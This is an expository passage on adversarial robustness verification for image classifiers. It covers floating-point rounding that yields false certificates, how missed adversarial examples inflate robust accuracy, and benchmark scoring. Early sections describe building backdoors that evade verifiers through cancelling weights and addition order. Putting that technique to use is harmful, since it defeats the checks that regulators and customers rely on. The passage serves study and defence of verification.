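An attacker who designs the network can also place errors far inside the ball. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) uses a neuron that adds ω, −ω and 1. The exact sum is always 1, but the computed sum can depend on the order of addition. If ω = 1,000 and the arithmetic keeps three digits, then 1,000 − 1,000 + 1 gives 1, while 1,000 + 1 − 1,000 gives 0 because 1,001 rounds to 1,000. The same can happen in double precision once ω exceeds 2⁵³.

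The running network adds the 1 last and gets 1. MIPVerify passes the problem to an optimisation solver, and users have little control over the order in which the solver adds numbers. All three solvers Zombori and colleagues tried missed the neuron's real output under every combination of settings. The neuron therefore works as a switch that the verifier treats as permanently off.

They used the switch to add a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour) to an MNIST network trained to withstand l∞ changes of 0.1. If the top-left pixel rises above 0.05, the network's output shifts to the next digit. That pixel is 0 in every MNIST image, so ordinary testing never activates the backdoor. MIPVerify reported errors within the radius for 4.38% of test images, the same as without the backdoor, when the correct figure is 100%.

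A weight of 10¹⁷ would look suspicious, so the researchers also spread ω over 20 or 50 layers. With 20 layers and ω = 2⁵⁴, a typical weight is about 6.5. At that value of ω, these networks fooled all three solvers in more than 92% of cases, and at the larger values tested they did so in every case.

The trigger can also be the computer that runs the network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes backdoors triggered by the order of additions or the numerical precision. In 2025, researchers showed that every verifier they tested was vulnerable to attacks of this kind. A network could therefore classify an input correctly on the verifier's machine and misclassify it on the customer's, even with the same weights.

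Voráček and Hein (2022) showed in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* that randomized smoothing has a similar weakness. Their one-line base classifier takes a noisy pixel value x and returns class 1 if (x − a) + a equals x, where a is a fixed number. This is always true with real numbers, but with floating-point numbers it is true for almost every x made by adding noise to a and for only 46% of those made by adding noise to 0. The classifier's output depends on traces of the original pixel that rounding leaves in the last digits of x.

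For a = 210/255, smoothing certified a radius of 1.26, but the smoothed class changes at 0, which is 0.82 away. An extended version on CIFAR-10, with the ten classes merged into two, received certificates of radius 3 for all 1,000 test images used, but each of these images had an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to subtract a small safety margin from the radius. This sacrifices almost nothing, and subtracting 0.001 from 0.0709 would be enough in the three-digit example. But it is hard to know how much to subtract. Jin and colleagues constructed linear classifiers that still had misclassified inputs within the radius after 0.1 was subtracted. In an extreme example with huge inputs and tiny weights, the radius was wrong by about 1,000. In the MNIST network with the backdoor, misclassified inputs begin at half the reported radius.

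**Outward rounding.** Interval arithmetic can account for rounding if the computer rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. In the three-digit example, √2 lies between 1.41 and 1.42, so the safe radius is 0.1/1.42, rounded down to 0.0704, which is correctly below r\*. When Jin and colleagues computed radii this way, their attack on random linear classifiers stopped working under both threat models.

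However, the program still misclassifies (0.95, 0.0495), at distance 0.07036, because outward rounding corrected only the radius. A full fix must also account for rounding error in the scores. For sums just below 1, that error is at most 0.0005, so the verifier can subtract 0.0005 from the margin before computing the radius. The radius becomes 0.0995/1.42, or 0.0700 after rounding down, and the program classifies every input in that ball correctly.

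**A bound on the network's own rounding.** Murray extends this idea to deep networks. If the program's margin at x is m, the certifier reports a proof for radius ε only when

m − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

Here L is the steepest possible slope of the real-valued margin, E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E₂ bounds it at any other input in the ball. The certifier runs this check for each wrong class. The slope bound alone can't cover rounding error, because rounding can make the scores of two almost identical inputs differ by a fixed amount.

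The table shows the share of test inputs certified in single precision. In the last column, the certifier also runs the network in double precision and uses the measurements to tighten E₁ and E₂.

| Dataset | Rounding ignored | Rounding bounded | Bounded, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
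| CIFAR-10 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

CIFAR-10 loses the most because its inputs are large compared with the radius, and the bound on rounding error grows with the size of the input. Each check takes a few milliseconds. ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding in the network, lost far more on some of these models, even though Murray's comparison counted only part of ERAN's rounding error. On CIFAR-10, the share of images that ERAN certified and the network classified correctly fell from 41.3% to 3.0%. In double precision, neither tool lost any certificates.

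A verifier can avoid rounding in its own calculations by using exact arithmetic on fractions. Tobler et al. did this in their formally verified certifier, but computing the slope bound for one CIFAR-10 network took tens of hours. Murray's method uses double precision, tracks the rounding error and takes 19.5 seconds. Exact arithmetic in the verifier also doesn't account for rounding in the deployed network.

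Two proposed defences change the network. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps, so that the program can round away all numerical error after each operation. The proof then describes the program exactly, but researchers know less about training and verifying such networks. Zombori and colleagues instead change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. This left the accuracy of their MNIST network unchanged but stopped ω and −ω from cancelling. About half the time, the switch then stayed off permanently. Otherwise it still worked, but MIPVerify detected the backdoor on 98.3% of test images. The random changes target one trick, and their designers expect that other tricks exist.

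For smoothed image classifiers, Voráček and Hein offer a sound procedure that takes almost no extra time. On the ordinary classifiers they tested, its certificates were very similar to the unsound ones, so there is little reason not to use it.

### Does a tiny overshoot matter?

A misclassified input inside a region reported as verified usually doesn't matter in practice if nobody has manipulated the network. An error at distance 333.6087764918924 is no more dangerous than one just outside the certified ball, so an operator who could tolerate an error just outside could tolerate this one too. Murray tested the certifier of Tobler et al. on three image classifiers at their standard radii, using PGD to look for a misclassified image within the ball of each certified test image, and found none. A different search did find false certificates, but only for balls with radii between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and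 2 × 10⁻⁶, around inputs chosen to lie almost on the decision boundary. PGD could have missed some errors at the standard radii, but most images passed the certifier's check by a margin much larger than the possible rounding error.

Someone who supplies the weights can cause false certificates on ordinary test images at standard radii. Murray added a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the next layer. With real numbers this has almost no effect. In single precision, numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding partly erases the small differences that separate the classes. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but PGD now found misclassified inputs inside 24 of the certified balls. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and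 370 on CIFAR-10, which was 7.9% of the CIFAR-10 network's certificates. The true totals may be higher.

A certifier that assumes exact real arithmetic can't distinguish the manipulated networks from the originals, because their slopes and margins are nearly the same. Murray's certifier issued no certificates for the manipulated networks at those radii. Voráček and Hein compare the risk to the diesel scandal, in which carmakers' software lowered emissions when it detected a laboratory test. A regulator or customer who relies on certificates for a supplier's network therefore needs a verifier that accounts for rounding, while a developer checking their own network in double precision can mostly ignore the problem.

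Low precision is a concern even without an attacker. When Murray ran the same three classifiers in half precision, which keeps about three decimal digits, false certificates appeared at radii of up to 9 × 10⁻³, thousands of times larger than in single precision. Neither Murray's certifier nor ERAN could certify any input at that precision.

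## How missed examples distort robustness estimates

Researchers usually report robustness as a single percentage, the robust accuracy at a chosen radius ε, and estimate it with an attack. Every error the attack misses makes this percentage too high. How much too high depends on the attack and on how many inputs have their nearest error just inside that radius.

### From distances to robust accuracy

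Set both r\* and d to zero for inputs that the model misclassifies even when unaltered. An input is robust at radius ε if r\* is above ε, and the attack counts it as robust if d is above ε. Since d is never smaller than r\*, the attack never counts a robust input as vulnerable. It can only make the opposite mistake, so

estimated robust accuracy − true robust accuracy = share of inputs with r\* ≤ ε < d

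For a fixed-radius attack such as PGD, the right-hand side is the share of inputs whose ball contains an error when the attack finds none. This share was 9.76 percentage points for the worst of the four networks that Tjeng and colleagues checked with their exact solver.

Suppose the true distance r\* from each test input to its nearest misclassified input is spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, the radius is 0.1, and the attack always finds a misclassified input 5% farther away than the nearest one. The attack then misses errors with r\* between 0.1/1.05 = 0.0952 and 0.1, which make up 0.0048/0.2, or 2.4%, of the test set. The true robust accuracy is 50%, but the attack's estimate is 52.4%.

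The same attack's error can be much larger or smaller on another model with the same true robust accuracy of 50%. If the distances to the nearest misclassified input are spread evenly between 0.08 and 0.12, five times as many inputs fall in the narrow band below 0.1 where the attack fails, and the estimate is 61.9%. If half the distances are below 0.05 and the other half above 0.15, no inputs fall in that band and the estimate is exactly 50%.

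The average overestimate doesn't determine the error in robust accuracy either. Suppose distances are again spread evenly from 0 to 0.2, and an attack finds the exact distance on 90% of inputs but overestimates it by 50% on the other 10%, chosen at random. The average overestimate is also 5%, but the attack adds only 1.7 points to robust accuracy. It also wrongly counts different inputs as robust, including some with misclassified points only 0.067 away, well inside the ball.

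### How unequal gaps reverse a ranking

An attack that overshot by the same percentage on every model would still rank the models correctly by distance, but if the percentage varies, the order can reverse. Suppose model A is the one-neuron network, whose nearest error is at r\* = 0.6, and the attack finds one at d = 1. Model B's nearest error is at 0.7, and the attack finds one at 0.75. B is more robust by 0.1, but the attack's distances make A look more robust by 0.25, because the search gap is 0.4 for A and only 0.05 for B.

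Testing at a fixed radius doesn't avoid the problem:

| Radius ε | Model A | Model B | Attack's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | Has an error, missed | No error | Both robust |
| 0.72 | Has an error, missed | Has an error, missed | Both robust |
| 0.80 | Has an error, missed | Has an error, found | Only A robust |

The attack makes the two models look tied at 0.65, where B is better, and makes A look better at 0.80, where neither is robust.

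A similar distortion occurs, on a smaller scale, with AutoAttack, the package of attacks behind RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. Scionis and colleagues compared AutoAttack with their own 12,000-pass ensemble. At an l2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the ensemble's robust accuracies were 0.1 to 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack's for 11 of the 12 networks trained against l∞ changes; the twelfth was already at 0%. For the four networks trained against l2 changes, the two results differed by at most 0.1 points. AutoAttack's misses therefore make the l∞-trained networks look more robust than they are relative to the l2-trained ones.

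The differences between AutoAttack's estimates and the ensemble's were enough to reverse the ranking of two networks. AutoAttack estimated robust accuracy at 70.9% for an l∞-trained network and 70.3% for an l2-trained one, while the ensemble's estimates were 70.1% and 70.4%. The test used 1,000 images, so the l2-trained network's lead under the ensemble is three images, which doesn't establish that it is more robust. But five of the 20 networks were within 1.6 points of each other under AutoAttack, so errors of this size can matter when ranking networks with similar scores.

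### Comparing classes and groups

Fairness audits compare groups of inputs on one model. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, asked whether some groups, such as people of one ethnicity in a set of face photographs, are easier to attack than others. For each group, they plotted the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and that lie farther than τ from the decision boundary, as a function of τ. They compared the area under each group's curve with the area under the curve for all other inputs.

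The area under the curve equals the group's mean distance, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. An input at distance 0.3 counts as robust for every τ below 0.3, so it adds a strip of width 0.3 to the area. The area therefore depends on accuracy as well as robustness. If the correctly classified inputs in two groups have the same mean distance of 0.3, but the model is right on 90% of one group and 60% of the other, the areas are 0.27 and 0.18.

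When distances are measured with attacks, each group's mean is too large by the group's mean search gap. Suppose the true means are 0.50 and 0.52, and the attack overestimates the mean distance by 10% for the first group and 2% for the second. The measured means are then 0.55 and 0.53, so the second group appears more vulnerable even though the first group is.

Nanda and colleagues checked the method on logistic regression, a linear model for which they could compute exact distances. They used 151 groups, defined by class label, gender or ethnicity, from five versions of image datasets. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner each gave the right direction for 125 groups, or 83%. Certified radii from randomized smoothing gave the right direction for 101, or 67%, compared with about half for guessing.

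DeepFool's poor performance here is odd, because on a linear model its first step is exact apart from the final 2% overshoot, which cancels when one group's mean is divided by another's. Search gaps alone probably don't explain the 26 wrong answers. The attack software may be responsible, or the limits on pixel values, which a formula for the distance to a flat boundary can ignore. Some groups may also differ so little that any small error changes the sign.

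On five convolutional networks, where exact distances could not be computed, the two attacks agreed on the direction in 708 of 755 comparisons. This 94% agreement is limited evidence because both attacks start at the original input and follow gradients, so they can miss the same nearby errors. Smoothing is a more independent check, but its radii apply to the smoothed classifier, and Nanda and colleagues warn against giving that comparison too much weight. Some results do hold across methods. On the face photographs, the group labelled Black was less robust under both attacks and under smoothing on the networks tested.

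### Scoring an attack against a pool

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) introduced the pool-based score that Scionis and colleagues later used. The benchmark allowed each of 102 attack implementations 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, and recorded the closest adversarial example each one found at any point in its run. For fixed-radius attacks, it added a search over radii.

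For every image, the pool's distance is the smallest that any of the attacks found. Let E be the largest of these distances, which is the radius at which the pool's robust accuracy falls to zero, and let ρ₀ be the model's ordinary accuracy. The attack's optimality on one model is

(ρ₀E − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ₀E − area under the pool's curve)

where both areas stop at E. An attack that matches the pool on every image scores 1, and one that finds nothing within E scores 0. Averaging over models gives the final score.

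Suppose three images are all classified correctly, and the pool's distances for them are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Then E is 0.6, and the area under the pool's curve is their mean, 0.4. An attack that finds distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 has a mean of 0.433, so it scores (0.6 − 0.433)/(0.6 − 0.4) = 0.83.

Now suppose the true distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and every attack in the pool misses the nearer errors for the same reason. The calculation doesn't change, so an attack that finds 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 still scores 1, although each distance is twice r\*. With the exact distances in the formula instead of the pool's, E would be 0.3 and the attack would score 0.33.

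An attack can also score near 1 when its distances are noticeably larger than the pool's. If the pool's distances lie evenly between 0 and 0.2 and the attack's are all 5% larger, the attack scores 0.952. If one image in a thousand has a pool distance of 1 instead, E becomes 1 and the score rises to 0.994, although the attack's distances are still 5% too large on the other images. A score of 99% therefore doesn't mean that the attack's distances are within 1% of the pool's.

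The benchmark is better at exposing bad software, because one good implementation of an attack is enough to show that another is failing. Under l1 on CIFAR-10, the original version of APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored about 26%. The Toolbox version used five random starts by default instead of one, and used up its passes before it could try smaller radii. Under l2 on ImageNet, the original version scored only 36.2%, while the version in another library, AdvLib, which used a different loss, scored 95.9%. If a paper says only that it used APGD, readers can't tell which of these versions it used.

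An attack's success rate with no limit on distance is a simpler check. Some change always turns an image into one of another class, so a working attack should eventually succeed on every image. The Brendel-Bethge attack in Foolbox, another library, succeeded on only 38% to 43% of CIFAR-10 images. This failure also weakens the pool, because Brendel-Bethge starts from a misclassified input and so searches differently from most other attacks. In UG100, removing it hurt the MNIST pool more than removing any other attack.

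No attack in AttackBench reached 100%, which means that each one missed errors that others found.

### Building ensembles, and comparing whole curves

Running a whole pool takes too much computation for routine use. The greedy procedure that Scionis and colleagues used to build their 12,000-pass ensembles can also build ensembles with 4,000 or 8,000 passes per image. At each step it adds the passes that raise the optimality score most per pass. Each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so an evaluator can stop early and resume later.

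Scionis and colleagues chose the ensembles using 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others. The average scores on the two sets differed by less than 0.4 percentage points. With the largest budget, the average on the 13 new networks was 98.9% under l1 and 99.6% under both l2 and l∞. These results show that the choice of attacks transfers to new networks, but they can't expose adversarial examples that every attack in the pool misses, because the same pool supplies the reference distances for both sets. The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, and they acknowledge that it doesn't faithfully evaluate defences that obscure their gradients.

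The ensembles did best compared with AutoAttack under l2. On one ImageNet network at a radius of 3, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the largest ensemble, so AutoAttack overestimated robust accuracy by at least 4.8 points on those images. AutoAttack used only about 2,200 passes per image there, but the 4,000-pass ensemble had already lowered robust accuracy to 16.8%. Under l∞, AutoAttack was stronger by an average of 0.2 points at the standard radii.

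Scionis and colleagues also argue against testing at a single radius. They reran AutoAttack on each model at ten radii and ranked the models at different radii. Under l2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking. Under l∞, all ten ImageNet defences moved at least two.

These shifts in ranking are a separate problem from missed examples, because true rankings can also change with the radius. At an l2 radius of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network trained only against l∞ perturbations had a robust accuracy of 70.3%, compared with 58.9% for one trained against l1, l2 and l∞ perturbations together. At larger radii their order reversed. Some of the other shifts may mean little, since a difference of one or two points can move a model several places.

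To rank defences without choosing a radius, they divide the area under each model's curve by the area under a "defense frontier", which uses the largest found distance among all the models for each image. By this measure, the second of those two networks scores slightly higher, at 60.4% against 59.5%. The area under a model's curve is its mean found distance, and the frontier is the same for every model, so the index ranks models by mean found distance.

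Using a curve avoids an arbitrary choice of ε, but the attack's misses still affect every point on it. Model A, with d = 1, would still rank above model B, with d = 0.75. A defence whose errors are hidden from gradient-based attacks would rank too high, and it might also raise the frontier, which would lower every other model's score. The average over all radii may also favour a model that does well only at irrelevant radii, so Scionis and colleagues advise looking at the part of the curve that matters for the intended use.

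They suggest a shortcut for rejecting new defences. If a candidate's curve after 4,000 passes is below an established model's curve after 12,000, testing can stop, because more passes can only lower the candidate's curve. The rule correctly predicts the larger ensemble's result, but it doesn't prove that the candidate is less robust, because the established model's curve may be too high. If A is the established model and B is the candidate, the rule rejects the better model.

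### Reporting certified and attack-based accuracy together

An interval from the certified accuracy to the attack-based accuracy shows the remaining uncertainty. One model is definitely more robust than another at radius ε if its certified accuracy is higher than the other's attack-based accuracy. The same rule works for comparing two groups on one model. For models A and B, only a better attack on A could show which is more robust. No certificate could, because the attack found a distance of 1 for A, which is larger than B's true distance of 0.7.

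Maleki, Adibi and colleagues tested two small MNIST networks at an l∞ radius of 0.1. One was trained using a method based on semidefinite programming, and the other using a method based on linear programming. The semidefinite relaxation is slower but often tighter.

| Network's training | Certified, linear programming | Certified, semidefinite programming | Upper limit from PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
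| Semidefinite | 42% | 88% | 90% |
| Linear | 82% | 88% | 88% |

The linear certificates alone make the second network look almost twice as robust as the first. With the semidefinite certificates, the second network's robust accuracy is exactly 88% on the inputs tested, and the first's is between 88% and 90%. The first network is therefore at least as robust on these inputs. The linear certificates ranked it lower because they underestimated its robustness by more. The semidefinite verifier took about five and a half hours per input.

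A wide interval is of little use, and the interval usually widens as the radius grows. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports this for networks that label every pixel of a photograph, even after taking the best of three attacks on each image. It attributes the widening to certificates that become looser at larger radii, and possibly also to attacks that are too weak. The width also depends on the verifier. In *SDP-CROWN* (2025), the lower bounds from α-CROWN, an incomplete verifier, fell rapidly as the l2 radius grew on a large CIFAR-10 network, and the new method significantly narrowed the gap to PGD's result.

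The lower end must also come from a proof about the same classifier that was attacked. A certificate for a smoothed classifier and an attack on the original network bound different quantities. Estimates such as the CLEVER score are also unsuitable, because they can be too high. In the l2 tests by Siedel and colleagues, the score was above the attack's distance for 14% to 37% of images, depending on the model and the number of samples. Each of those scores must be wrong, because the attack had found a misclassified input at a smaller distance. For one model under l∞, even the mean score (0.0128) was above the mean attack distance (0.0102). Scores between r\* and d are also wrong, but this comparison can't detect them. Even a proven lower end can be slightly too high if the verifier ignores rounding.

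### Exact checks on a subsample

Running a complete verifier on a random sample of the inputs where an attack found no error gives an estimate of how many errors the attack missed. Each sampled input needs one query at radius ε.

In the worked case, the attack found no error for 52.4% of inputs, but 2.4 percentage points of that figure came from inputs that did have an error in the ball. In a random sample of 200 inputs for which the attack found no error, the verifier should find counterexamples for about nine. Multiplying 9/200 by 52.4 gives the correct estimate of 2.4 points, with a sampling error of roughly 1.5 points either way at 95% confidence. If the verifier proved all 200 balls free of errors, the attack's figure would probably be less than 0.8 points too high.

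Timeouts quickly make this estimate imprecise. If the verifier finds nine counterexamples but leaves 20 inputs undecided, the estimate could be anywhere from 2.4 to 7.6 points before accounting for sampling error. Excluding the undecided inputs assumes that they resemble the rest, which is unlikely. Proofs are hardest when r\* is just above ε, and an attack with a small search gap misses errors when r\* is just below ε. The undecided inputs may therefore include many of the missed errors.

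More computation helps up to a point. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen designed their group verifier to decide every ball in a set, because incomplete methods may not show a network's true robustness. But the share of undecided cases can rise steeply with the radius, as it did in the l0 tests by Deng and colleagues. On networks far too difficult for a complete verifier, most of the sample would time out.

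### Correcting the distances

If an attack always overestimated the distance by 5%, dividing its distances by 1.05 would remove the error. Marro and Lombardi propose a correction of this kind, based on a straight line fitted to the found and exact distances in UG100. They suggest that quantile fitting may be more reliable, which estimates a distance that r\* exceeds in a chosen share of cases, such as 95%, instead of a typical value.

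A correction works less well when the overestimate varies between inputs. Suppose an attack finds the exact distance for 90% of inputs and overestimates it by 50% for the rest, and all its distances are divided by 1.05. If the true distances are spread evenly from 0 to 0.2 and the radius is 0.1, the correction lowers the reported robust accuracy from 51.7% to 49.25%, which is closer to the true 50%. But it also causes more inputs to be counted wrongly. Before the correction, 1.7% of inputs were wrongly counted as robust. Afterwards, 1.5% are wrongly counted as robust and 2.25% as vulnerable, and these errors partly cancel in the total.

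Counter-Attack, the system Marro and Lombardi propose, runs an attack on every incoming input and passes the input to a slower model or a person if there is a differently labelled input within ε. Without the correction above, each of these warnings is justified, because the attack has found an actual example. With it, the system would raise false alarms on 2.25% of inputs and catch only slightly more of the vulnerable ones.

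In this case, a cautious quantile correction would have to divide every distance by 1.5 to keep the corrected distances below r\* for 95% of inputs. This would lower the reported robust accuracy to 27.5%.

Unlike the attack's original figure, a figure corrected this way is also not guaranteed to be an upper limit. An evaluator who publishes a corrected figure should publish the original beside it.

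The hardest problem is applying a correction fitted on small networks to large ones. Marro and Lombardi fitted theirs under l∞ on the small networks in UG100, and they say their results may not hold for other models or data. On MNIST, dividing their attack pool's distances by 1.04 would correct for its average error. Croce and colleagues attacked an l∞-trained MNIST network under l2, and Carlini-Wagner's median distance was at least 67% too large. The same correction would leave it at least 60% too large.
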